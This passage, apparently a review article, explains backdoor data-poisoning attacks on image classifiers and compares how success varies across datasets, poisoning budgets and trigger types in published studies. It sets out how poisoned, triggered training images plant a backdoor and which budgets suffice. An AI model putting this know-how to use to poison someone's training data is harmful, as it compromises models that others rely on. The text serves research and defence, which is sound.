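# Why some image datasets are easier to backdoor than others

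## Backdoor attacks on image classifiers and the datasets used to test them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "bird" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a training set of labelled examples. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model through its training data. It appears only when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch in a corner or faint noise over the whole picture. The model then outputs the target class, which is the label the attacker wants, but it works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures.

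How well a backdoor attack works depends heavily on the dataset. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the same standard patch attack on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, two widely used collections of small photographs. They altered 0.05% of the training images in each and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 passes over the data. On CIFAR-10, with 25 of 50,000 images altered, the trigger sent 88.12% of test images from other classes to the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 50 of 100,000 images altered, it did so for only 0.39%. The rate was 0.13% for a Tiny-ImageNet model trained without poisoned data, so the attack had almost no effect.

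Several differences between the two datasets could explain the gap. Tiny-ImageNet has 20 times as many classes, a tenth as many images in each class and four times as many pixels in each image. Its images are also harder to classify.

### How altered training images plant a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the patch attack, assuming a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer and controls the whole process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a much weaker attacker can succeed. Without knowing the network or the rest of the training set, this attacker planted a backdoor in a face recognition system by adding about 50 images to some 600,000, with a success rate above 90%. Comparisons between datasets mostly concern this weaker kind of attacker, who can tamper with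 some of the data but doesn't control the training.

Take a patch attack with "bird" as the target class. The attacker picks a few pictures of trucks, cats and ships, puts the patch on each and changes the labels to "bird". The victim then trains as usual, which means adjusting the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

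Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the output moves away from the label.

A patched truck with the label "bird" carries a large penalty at first. The network cannot get rid of it by treating wheels and cabs as signs of a bird, because that would raise the penalty on thousands of ordinary trucks. What the mislabelled pictures share, and ordinary pictures lack, is the patch. Weights that turn the patch into strong evidence for "bird" lower the penalty on every poisoned image at almost no cost elsewhere. At test time the attacker puts the patch on a new picture, and that evidence outweighs whatever the picture shows. (A large network does have another way out. It can memorise the poisoned pictures one by one, in which case the patch does little on new images.)

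In a classifier of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had no such filters, which they attributed partly to signs appearing at many sizes and angles, but it did have three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training loss usually falls faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The patch attack was an exception, and they guess that this is because the random changes routinely made to training images interfere with such a small trigger.

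### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. Write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for its true class and $t$ for the target class. The attack success rate, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it, is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

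and clean accuracy is

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big]$$

where $f_\theta$ now stands for the class the network chooses. In practice both are shares of a test set. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. The nine classes other than the target supply 9,000 of them, so a success rate of 88.12% means that about 7,930 changed sides. The condition $y \neq t$ keeps out pictures of the target class itself, which a working classifier would assign to that class anyway.

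A drop in clean accuracy could alert the victim to an attack. In the opening example, poisoning barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 95.59% to 94.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.82% to 64.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. A victim who checked only this number could not have told which of the two attacks had worked.

The poison count is the number of altered training images. The global poisoning rate is that count divided by the size of the whole training set, and it was 0.05% in both of the opening runs. The target-class poisoning rate is the fraction of images labelled as the target class that are altered. Attacks with faint triggers also have a perturbation bound, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. It is written as a fraction of 255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255.

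Success rates from different studies do not always measure the same thing. Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, which is stricter than the formula requires. Some attacks work from a single source class, so their success rates cover only images from that class. Other studies use test-time amplification, which makes the trigger stronger on the test images than on the poisoned training images. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, kept their trigger within 16/255 during training and tripled it to 48/255 for testing.

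The success rate measured on models with no backdoor also varies between datasets. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied their trigger to such models, which assigned 5.20% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class, against less than 0.1% on each of the three other datasets. A 5% success rate could therefore mean no backdoor effect on CIFAR-10 but a small, real effect on another dataset.

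### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

The patched truck labeled "bird" is an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks at these images can see that the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 images this way, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the training set by how poorly each label fit its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits.

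A clean-label attack alters only images whose labels remain correct, usually images of the target class. For example, the attacker adds a patch to a picture of a bird and keeps the label "bird", so a person inspecting the data finds no wrong label. The attacker hopes the network will still connect the patch with the label.

Training puts much less pressure on a network to learn a backdoor patch from a correctly labelled image than from a mislabelled one. A picture of a bird already contains wings and a beak, which the network has learned to associate with "bird" from thousands of other training images. Once the network recognises the bird, the loss on the poisoned picture is close to zero, and the patch can do little to reduce it further. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient that raises the score of an image's labelled class has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability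 the network already gives to that label. A patched truck labelled "bird" might have $p = 0.01$ and a gradient of 0.99, while a patched bird with $p = 0.95$ has a gradient of 0.05, about a twentieth as large.

In experiments, the standard patch has usually worked poorly on correctly labelled images. Turner and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, trying each of the ten classes as the target. Even when they altered 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the patch had a success rate of 88.12% with 25 falsely labelled images but 2.60% with 25 correctly labelled ones. They found that the patch does become effective on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images once the attacker alters about 70% of the target class, though few real attackers could control that much of a class. The statement in *An Overview of Backdoor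 Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) that methods designed for false labels do not work with true ones is therefore slightly too strong.

Six attacks recur in comparisons between datasets. The first two normally use false labels, though researchers also run them with true labels for comparison.

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, is the patch attack described above. In one of their tests a sticker the size of a Post-it note made a network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.
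- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint image, such as a cartoon or random noise, into the whole picture.
- The label-consistent attack, from Turner and colleagues, slightly distorts target-class images so that their natural content is harder to learn, then adds a patch. With the patch removed, the network's loss on these images stayed high throughout training, which indicates that it was classifying them by the patch.
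- The hidden-trigger attack comes from Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Its poisoned images show no trigger at all, but inside a network they produce nearly the same signals as triggered images of another class. Saha and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning, that is, by further training a model that had already learned from another dataset.
- Narcissus, from Zeng and colleagues, uses faint noise computed to make a substitute model more confident that an image belongs to the target class. The trigger then acts as an exaggerated feature of that class, and the labels stay true.
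- Checkerboard, from Yang and colleagues, adds a faint grid of alternately lighter and darker pixels to target-class images. The pattern is the same for every dataset, and it stands out because neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be alike.

### The datasets

The table lists seven common test datasets by number of classes. The figures for CIFAR-10 come from Krizhevsky, those for GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet from Wu and colleagues, those for PubFig from Zeng and colleagues, and the rest from Yang and colleagues. The averages are calculated by dividing these figures.

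| Dataset | Content | Resolution in pixels | Classes | Training images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-8 | Celebrity faces | 64×64 | 8 | 162,770 | 20,346 on average, very uneven |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Varies, often resized to 32×32 | 43 | 39,209 | 912 on average, uneven |
| PubFig | Faces of public figures | 224×224 | 83 | 12,454 | 150 on average |
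| CIFAR-100 | Animals, plants and objects | 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| ImageNet, 100-class subset | Varied photographs | 224×224 | 100 | 129,395 | 1,294 on average |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Varied photographs | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |

The classes of CelebA-8 are the eight combinations of three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling). The class that Yang and colleagues chose as their main target holds 46,088 images, more than a quarter of the data. The images in GTSRB are not all independent, because many show the same physical sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) explain in *Man vs. Computer* that they built the dataset from video shot from a moving car and kept 30 frames of each sign. An average class of 912 training images therefore shows only about 30 different signs.

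Resolution is partly the experimenter's choice. The GTSRB images range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, according to their publisher, the Institut für Neuroinformatik, but Wu and colleagues list them at 32×32. They also list CIFAR-100 at 64×64, double its native width and height, which could be a deliberate enlargement or a mistake.

The larger difficulty is that the columns are correlated. Over the first four rows, the number of classes rises from 8 to 83 while the average class shrinks from about 20,000 images to 150. Part of this is arithmetic, since the size of a training set equals the number of classes times the average class size, and changing one of the three changes at least one other. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the closest to a matched pair, with the same resolution and the same total number of images. But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images in each,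 and a difference in attack success between them could come from either. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have the same number of images per class, but Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes and four times as many pixels per image. The two face datasets differ in both class size and resolution. An average CelebA-8 class is more than 130 times the size of an average PubFig class, and a PubFig image has about 12 times as many pixels as a CelebA-8 image.

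Experimenters also vary the training and attack settings between datasets. Zeng and colleagues trained for 60 passes on PubFig and 200 on the other two datasets, and used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) for PubFig than for the others. They also randomly rotated training images from PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet but not CIFAR-10, so the two runs in the opening example differ in more than the data. Yang and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255 on the ImageNet subset and 10/255 on their other datasets.

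## How much attack success differs between datasets

The patch attack that worked on CIFAR-10 and failed on Tiny-ImageNet is an extreme case, but gaps of 30 points or more between datasets are common in published tables. The apparent size of a gap depends partly on what the experimenter kept equal. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. Altering 50 target-class images in each dataset keeps the poison count and the global rate equal, but the target-class rate is 1% in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100. Altering 1% of the target class in each means altering 50 images in CIFAR-10 and 5 in CIFAR-100. Both designs are reasonable, but they can give opposite impressions of which dataset is easier to backdoor.

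### Altering the same share of the target class

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, wanted to know why attacks designed for images fail on video. They ran the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, VOC2012-10, UCF-101 and UCF-10, each time altering 30% of the target class and using a patch that covered 1% of the picture. VOC2012-10 consists of photographs from ten random classes of VOC2012, used at 224×224 pixels. UCF-101 contains video clips of 101 human actions, and UCF-10 covers ten of those actions, chosen at random. The victim model was a ResNet-50 for the images and I3D, a video network, for the clips.

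| Dataset | Classes | Pixels | Items per class | Poison count | Global rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32×32 | 500 | 150 | 0.3% | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | 10 | 224×224 | about 400 | about 120 | about 3% | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 (video) | 10 | below 224×224 | about 100 | about 30 | about 3% | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 (video) | 101 | 224×224 | about 100 | 30 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

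The poison counts follow from the class sizes. Zhao and colleagues report around 400 images per class for VOC2012. Their UCF-101 target class had 101 training videos, and they altered 30 of them. The UCF-10 row is based on the assumption that its classes are about the same size.

Attack success was 34.5 percentage points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 also had a tenth as many poisoned images and a tenth as many images per class, so the lower success could come from either of these differences or from the larger number of classes.

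The 53-point drop in attack success from CIFAR-10 to VOC2012-10 is poor evidence about resolution, because the datasets also differ in size. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to high resolution, since both datasets have ten classes. But on VOC2012-10 the attacker also had about 120 altered images instead of 1,500, in classes of 400 instead of 5,000, and the whole training set had about 4,000 images instead of 50,000. Their table labels CIFAR-100 a "sparse dataset" and VOC2012-10 an ordinary one, even though VOC2012-10 has smaller classes, but later in the paper they call VOC2012 sparse because it has 400 images per class.

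VOC2012-10 is a better comparison for CIFAR-100. The two have similar class sizes and poison counts, and the attack on VOC2012-10 has the advantage of fewer classes and a global poisoning rate ten times as high. Its success rate was still 18.5 points lower, so something other than class size, poison count or the number of classes must have reduced it. The cause could be the resolution, the content of the photographs, or the small amount of training data overall.

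The attack did almost twice as well on the video dataset UCF-10 as on VOC2012-10, with the same number of classes and about a quarter as many poisoned examples. This suggests that video isn't inherently hard to attack, but other factors may have affected the result. Zhao and colleagues list UCF-10 as low resolution, like the CIFAR datasets, and the smaller frames may have helped the attack. The I3D network they fine-tuned had also already been trained on Kinetics-400, a large video dataset.

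Attack success fell from 47.2% on UCF-10 to 1.1% on UCF-101. The larger number of classes seems to explain the fall, because the kind of video, the network, the class size and the poison count all stayed about the same. With class size and poison count fixed, adding classes necessarily increased the total data, from roughly 1,000 videos to 10,000, and lowered the global poisoning rate tenfold. The frames were also larger in UCF-101, though they could have been kept the same size, and resolution may account for part of the fall.

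The target class may also have changed, because Zhao and colleagues always used the first class in alphabetical order, and the random ten may not have included the first of the 101. This probably doesn't matter much, since they repeated the attack on UCF-101 with ten different target classes and the success rate never exceeded 3.8%. If the patch only made the network guess at random among the wrong classes, it would pick the target about 11% of the time with ten classes and 1% of the time with 101, which would explain at most 10 points of the 46-point gap.

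UCF-101 is not hard to backdoor with a stronger trigger. Zhao and colleagues built one by optimising it against a trained network until it pushed videos of every other class towards the target. With the same 30 altered videos, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, with rates from 70.2% to 91.3% across the ten target classes. It succeeded 81.0% of the time on HMDB-51, a video dataset with about half as many classes, so the number of classes made no visible difference to this attack.

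### Altering the same share of the whole training set

The opening example came from a larger comparison in which Zeng and colleagues ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10, PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18. They set the global rate at 0.05% for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and at 0.024% for PubFig, which is three images. The target classes were "bird" in CIFAR-10, the singer Miley Cyrus in PubFig and "bullfrog" in Tiny-ImageNet.

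| | CIFAR-10 | PubFig | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | 25 | 3 | 50 |
| Target-class rate (clean-label attacks) | 0.5% | about 2% | 10% |
| Patch, false labels | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blend, false labels | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |
| Patch, true labels | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blend, true labels | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Label-consistent | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Hidden-trigger (one source class) | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
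| Sleeper Agent (one source class) | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| Narcissus | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |

Sleeper Agent is a clean-label attack that distorts target-class images so that training on them changes the network's weights in the same direction as training on mislabelled images with the trigger would. The 2% for PubFig is based on assuming a target class of average size.

Every attack did worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though Tiny-ImageNet had twice as many poisoned images and 20 times the poisoning rate within the target class. A smaller poisoning budget therefore cannot explain the gap. Class size, the number of classes, resolution, content and difficulty all remain possible explanations.

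Augmentation, the random changes made to training images, is another possible cause, because Zeng and colleagues rotated the Tiny-ImageNet images but not the CIFAR-10 ones. Rotation could move a corner patch or cut part of it off, which might have made the patch harder to learn on Tiny-ImageNet. But augmentation is unlikely to be the main cause. The Blend trigger covers the whole picture, so rotation can't remove it in the same way, yet Blend's success rate fell just as completely, from 77.99% on CIFAR-10 to 0.47% on Tiny-ImageNet.

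Most of the clean-label attack success rates are too close to zero to rank the datasets confidently. Tiny-ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so the 4.00% for Sleeper Agent is an average of two images per run.

On PubFig, the odd one of the three datasets, the patch never worked, Blend worked about a third of the time, and Narcissus worked almost always, all with the same three-image budget. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Narcissus benefits from the similarity of face photographs and from the larger input size. They may be right, but PubFig has no single level of vulnerability, since it is the easiest of the three datasets for one attack and the hardest for another.

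Zeng and colleagues also amplified the Narcissus trigger threefold at test time. They used the same factor for all three datasets, so amplification doesn't directly favour any one of them. But it pushes the success rates towards 100%, where a real difference between CIFAR-10 and PubFig would be hard to see.

It also isn't clear how much of the 99.89% success rate comes from the three altered images. Narcissus computes its trigger to raise a network's confidence in the target class, and a strong version of such a pattern might fool a network that never saw a poisoned image. The results include only one success rate per dataset for unpoisoned models (0.00% on PubFig), although the eight attacks use several different triggers. They don't include a separate rate for the Narcissus trigger at its amplified strength.

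### Do the gaps close at higher poisoning rates?

A global rate of 0.05% is very low, and if datasets differ mainly in how many altered images an attack needs, the gaps between them should close at higher rates. BackdoorBench is the best available test of this, because Wu and colleagues ran every attack at global rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. In the 2022 version, they used basic training without augmentation, which removes one of the problems with the Narcissus comparison.

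Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, compare the four datasets using the same network (a PreAct-ResNet18) and with 5% of the training images altered in each. This is 2,500 images on each of the CIFAR datasets, about 1,960 on GTSRB and 5,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. The success of most attacks still varied between datasets. Blend varied least and the patch attack varied most. The patch attack did worse on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, but its success was much higher again on Tiny-ImageNet.

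The gaps between datasets remain at a 5% poisoning rate, at least for the patch. For Blend, they seem to shrink a great deal. In Zeng and colleagues' tests at 0.05%, Blend's success rate was 78% on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on Tiny-ImageNet, but in the other study, at 5%, it varied less between datasets than that of any other attack. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, training settings and Blend images, but the change is too large for those differences alone to explain.

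Wu and colleagues attribute the patch attack's recovery on Tiny-ImageNet to a larger patch. On the other datasets the patch was a white 3×3-pixel square, which covers 0.9% of a 32×32 image. Because both the dataset and the trigger changed, the Tiny-ImageNet result is hard to use for comparing datasets. The same issue may affect CIFAR-100, which BackdoorBench lists at 64×64 pixels. If the experimenters enlarged those images but kept the 3×3 patch, it covered only 0.2% of each image, which could partly explain the lower attack success on CIFAR-100.

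The experimenters attribute the weaker results on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB to these datasets being more complex than CIFAR-10. This is plausible for CIFAR-100, where the unpoisoned network had a clean accuracy of 70.51%, against 93.90% on CIFAR-10. It is less convincing for GTSRB, where the same network reached 98.46%, making traffic signs the easiest of the four datasets by that measure. However, GTSRB has more classes than CIFAR-10, and the experimenters trained on it for 50 passes instead of 100. Either difference could help explain the weaker results.

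There is indirect evidence that the gaps between datasets narrow further as the poisoning rate rises from 5% to 10%. In the extended version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that attack success on CIFAR-10 without any defence rises with the poisoning rate in most cases. They also tried four ways of choosing which images to alter on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The choice mattered at 1% but made little difference at 10%, which would make sense if most attacks were near their maximum success by then.

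The same high global poisoning rate also fills different shares of the target class on each dataset. At 5%, a dirty-label attack on Tiny-ImageNet adds about 5,000 triggered images to a target class with 500 genuine ones, so roughly ten of every eleven images with the target label contain the trigger. On CIFAR-10, one in three do. A clean-label attack often can't reach such rates because it can alter only images of the target class, which limits it to 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. All four datasets can therefore be compared at 5% only for attacks that change labels.

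BackdoorBench contains one clear ranking of the datasets, but it describes results after a defence, not attack success. A defended network may assign a triggered image to the target class, its true class, or some other class. Wu and colleagues found that the share assigned to some other class grows from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB to CIFAR-100 to Tiny-ImageNet, which is also the order of the number of classes. Much of this may be ordinary error, at least on Tiny-ImageNet, where their unpoisoned PreAct-ResNet18 misclassifies about 42% of test images.

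### Giving each dataset its own budget

Yang and colleagues tested Checkerboard on four datasets, with a separate budget for each. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 100 passes on each dataset and averaged each result over five runs. The success rates below were measured with a test trigger as strong as the training trigger.

| Dataset | Poison count | Target-class rate | Global rate | Perturbation bound | Success rate | Range over target classes |
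|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 10/255 | 95.72% | 90.35–96.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 0.1% | 10/255 | 96.39% | 95.65–99.98% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 10/255 | 100.00% | 100% for all eight |
| ImageNet, 100-class subset | 520 | 40% | 0.4% | 16/255 | 83.76% | 79.25–87.63% |

The datasets differ mainly in the budget the attack needed, while their success rates are fairly similar. The ImageNet subset needed 26 times as many altered images as CIFAR-10 and a stronger trigger, and its success rate was still 12 points lower. The choice of target class doesn't explain this gap, because the worst of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had a higher success rate than the best of the ten ImageNet classes. With equal budgets the gap would be far larger, since a single altered image gave 74.41% on CIFAR-10, while 460 gave 59.23% on the ImageNet subset. The two datasets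 differ in resolution, number of classes, class size and content.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded about as often on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-100 had 2.5 times as many poisoned images and 25 times the poisoning rate within the target class. This is compatible with the large gap that Zhao and colleagues found between the same two datasets, because they poisoned only a tenth as many images in CIFAR-100 as in CIFAR-10. The two studies also used different attacks, so they can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the poisoning budget.

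CIFAR-10 and CelebA-8 provide the cleanest comparison in the study because they had the same number of poisoned images, the same perturbation bound, and nearly the same number of classes. CelebA-8 had a larger target class (46,088 images against 5,000), a lower poisoning rate by both measures, and images with twice the width and height in pixels. The attack still succeeded every time on CelebA-8. Yang and colleagues suspect that a checkerboard stands out against the smooth surfaces of faces.

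On CelebA-8, though, ordinary classification errors can inflate weak results. The unpoisoned network misclassifies about 20% of its ordinary test images. If these errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong classes, about 3% of images would land in any given class. The share is probably higher for the target class, which is unusually large. The success rates of the label-consistent attack (6.11%) and Narcissus (8.29%) on CelebA-8 may therefore reflect little more than ordinary mistakes. The unpoisoned network's success rate of 0.01% doesn't rule this out, because Yang and colleagues measured it with the checkerboard trigger, and a different trigger could shift the network's errors toward different classes.

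### Why Narcissus scores 97% in one study and under 1% in another

Yang and colleagues also reran Narcissus. Its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.53%, or 0.97% with test-time amplification. Zeng and colleagues had reported 97.36% on the same dataset and type of network.

The two experiments used similar numbers of poisoned images, 20 and 25, but the rerun's triggers were weaker. Zeng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time. The rerun allowed up to 10/255 in training and tested at 10/255 and 15/255, so even its stronger test trigger was less than a third as strong as the original.

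Changing only the trigger's strength at test time can change the success rate this much. Yang and colleagues trained a network with a checkerboard trigger of strength 4/255. The attack succeeded 37.47% of the time when they tested the network with the same trigger, and 95.92% of the time when they tested the same network with a trigger of 10/255. The difference in test strength, together with the weaker training trigger, probably explains most of the gap between the two Narcissus results.

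But the trigger budget may not explain everything. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare the attacks on CIFAR-10, using each attack's published settings and 500 altered images. Narcissus reached 50.1%, about half its original success rate, despite using 20 times as many altered images. If the published settings included the threefold amplification, some other difference must have mattered. The rerun trained for 100 passes instead of 200, and its default target was the first class, "airplane", instead of "bird". The substitute model that produces the trigger may also have differed. None of the experiments separates these possibilities.

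The rerun also changes the order of the datasets. Of the four, Narcissus succeeded least often on CIFAR-10, behind CIFAR-100 (11.42%), the ImageNet subset (10.25%) and CelebA-8. In the original study, it succeeded much more often on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker controlled 0.4% of the target class on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% on CIFAR-100 and 40% on the ImageNet subset. This difference is a more likely reason for the low success rate on CIFAR-10 than any special resistance of the dataset.

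### Attacks without a trigger

Attacks do poorly on Tiny-ImageNet in the Narcissus comparison, but this isn't true of every kind of data poisoning. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, covers both backdoor attacks and triggerless attacks. A triggerless attack alters training images so that the network misclassifies one particular, unaltered test image.

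Some of the triggerless attacks did better on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The clearest example is Bullseye Polytope, which alters training images so that they surround the chosen test image in the network's internal representation. On Tiny-ImageNet, it succeeded in 100% and 10.5% of trials in two settings that start from a pretrained network, and in 44% when the victim trained from scratch. In the same three settings, a related attack, Convex Polytope, succeeded in 14%, 1% and 0% of trials, and the label-consistent backdoor attack succeeded in 3%, 1% and 0%. The label-consistent attack also did poorly in the Narcissus comparison.

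The 44% is a rough figure. Schwarzschild and colleagues use 100 batches of altered images in their standard procedure, but the margin printed beside this result, 9.93 points, is about the standard error that 25 trials would give. Even so, 44% is far above zero. The difference may arise because a triggerless attack has to move only one image across a class boundary, while a backdoor has to work on thousands of images that have little in common except the trigger. With 200 classes, the nearest boundary may be quite close.

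In the same benchmark, swapping the patches of two attacks and changing nothing else lowered the hidden-trigger attack's success rate by 8 points, to 51%, and the label-consistent attack's by 84 points, to 2%. The choice of patch can therefore affect success about as much as the largest differences between datasets, so the two effects can't be separated in studies that use different patches on different datasets.

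### Which rankings hold across attacks

Zeng et al. and Yang et al. each ran many attacks on the same datasets, so we can count how often a ranking holds across attacks. The table shows these counts for five pairs, using the unamplified results from Yang et al.

| Ranking | Study | Poison counts | Attacks that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-8 above CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 20 and 20 | 10 of 10 |
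| CIFAR-10 above Tiny-ImageNet | Zeng and colleagues | 25 and 50 | 8 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 above the ImageNet subset | Yang and colleagues | 20 and 520 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 above PubFig | Zeng and colleagues | 25 and 3 | 6 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 above CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | 20 and 50 | 5 of 10 |

The first two rankings are the most reliable. Attack success was higher on CelebA-8 with the same poison count and a lower poisoning rate, and for five of the ten attacks the gap was more than 25 points, which ordinary errors are unlikely to explain. Attack success was lower on Tiny-ImageNet even with a larger budget, although only three of the eight differences exceed 3 points (the patch and Blend attacks with false labels, and Narcissus). Both rankings apply to backdoors with small budgets. Tiny-ImageNet offers no general protection, since the patch attack's success recovered in BackdoorBench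 with a larger patch and 5,000 altered images.

The ImageNet subset is hard for most attacks, but three did much better there than on CIFAR-10. These were Narcissus; COMBAT, which trains a trigger generator jointly with a substitute model (57.68% success against 6.08%); and BAAT, which uses a generative model to edit visible attributes of the picture (93.40% against 34.99%). The attacks had 520 altered images on the ImageNet subset and 20 on CIFAR-10, so these three may benefit more than other attacks from extra altered images. BAAT also has no limit on how much it can change each image.

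The PubFig ranking has the opposite problem, since the attacker had only three images there. The two exceptions are Narcissus and Blend with true labels, and the difference for Blend is 0.15 points.

Neither CIFAR-10 nor CIFAR-100 is consistently easier to backdoor. CIFAR-10 was easier when Zhao and colleagues altered the same share of the target class in both datasets. It was also easier for the patch attack when Wu and colleagues altered the same share of each whole training set. When Yang and colleagues gave CIFAR-100 a larger poisoning budget than CIFAR-10, five of the ten attacks worked better on CIFAR-10 and five worked better on CIFAR-100.

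## Poison count, class size and number of classes

Class size and the number of classes may affect how easily an attacker can backdoor a dataset. Testing this requires separating their effects from that of the attacker's budget, which researchers measure in three ways.

### Three measures of the budget

Write $m$ for the poison count, $N$ for the number of training images and $N_t$ for the number of images in the target class. The global rate is $m/N$, and in a clean-label attack the target-class rate is $m/N_t$. If the dataset has $K$ classes of equal size, then $N_t = N/K$, and

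$$\frac{m}{N_t} = K \cdot \frac{m}{N}$$

So the target-class rate is $K$ times the global rate. A clean-label attacker can't alter more images than the target class contains, so $m \le N/K$ and the global rate is at most $1/K$.

A dirty-label attack enlarges the target class from $N_t$ to $N_t + m$ images, so the poisoned share of that class is $m/(N_t + m)$. This share stays below 100% however many images the attacker adds, and the $1/K$ ceiling doesn't apply.

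The table works through a global rate of 0.5% on three datasets with equal classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Poison count | Target-class rate, clean-label | Target-class rate, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 5% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 250 | 50% | 33% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 100% | 50% |

A clean-label attack that poisons 0.5% of the training set modifies 5% of the bird images in CIFAR-10 but all of the bullfrog images in Tiny-ImageNet. Such an attack can only poison images from the target class, so its maximum poisoning rate is that class's share of the dataset, $N_t/N$. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the maximum is about 0.1%. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* points out that even an attacker who controls 10% of an ImageNet class controls only 0.01% of the data, far less than most poisoning studies assume. The maximum is higher for larger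 classes. It is 28% for the large main target class of CelebA-8, compared with 12.5% if the eight classes were equal in size.

Papers often use "poisoning rate" for different quantities, including the poisoned share of one class and the poisoned share of the whole dataset. Turner and colleagues give percentages of one class for their clean-label attacks and percentages of the whole dataset for the dirty-label attack in their appendix. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a defence paper, also calculates the rate within one class for clean-label attacks only. On a dataset with ten equal classes, a rate of 0.1 would then mean 10% of all images for a dirty-label attack and 1% for a clean-label one. At that rate in the 2026 study, the label-consistent attack succeeded only 1.78% of the time, and SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a faint wave pattern,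 succeeded 48.18% of the time. The experimenters therefore raised the rate to 0.5 for these two attacks.

### How success rises with the poison count

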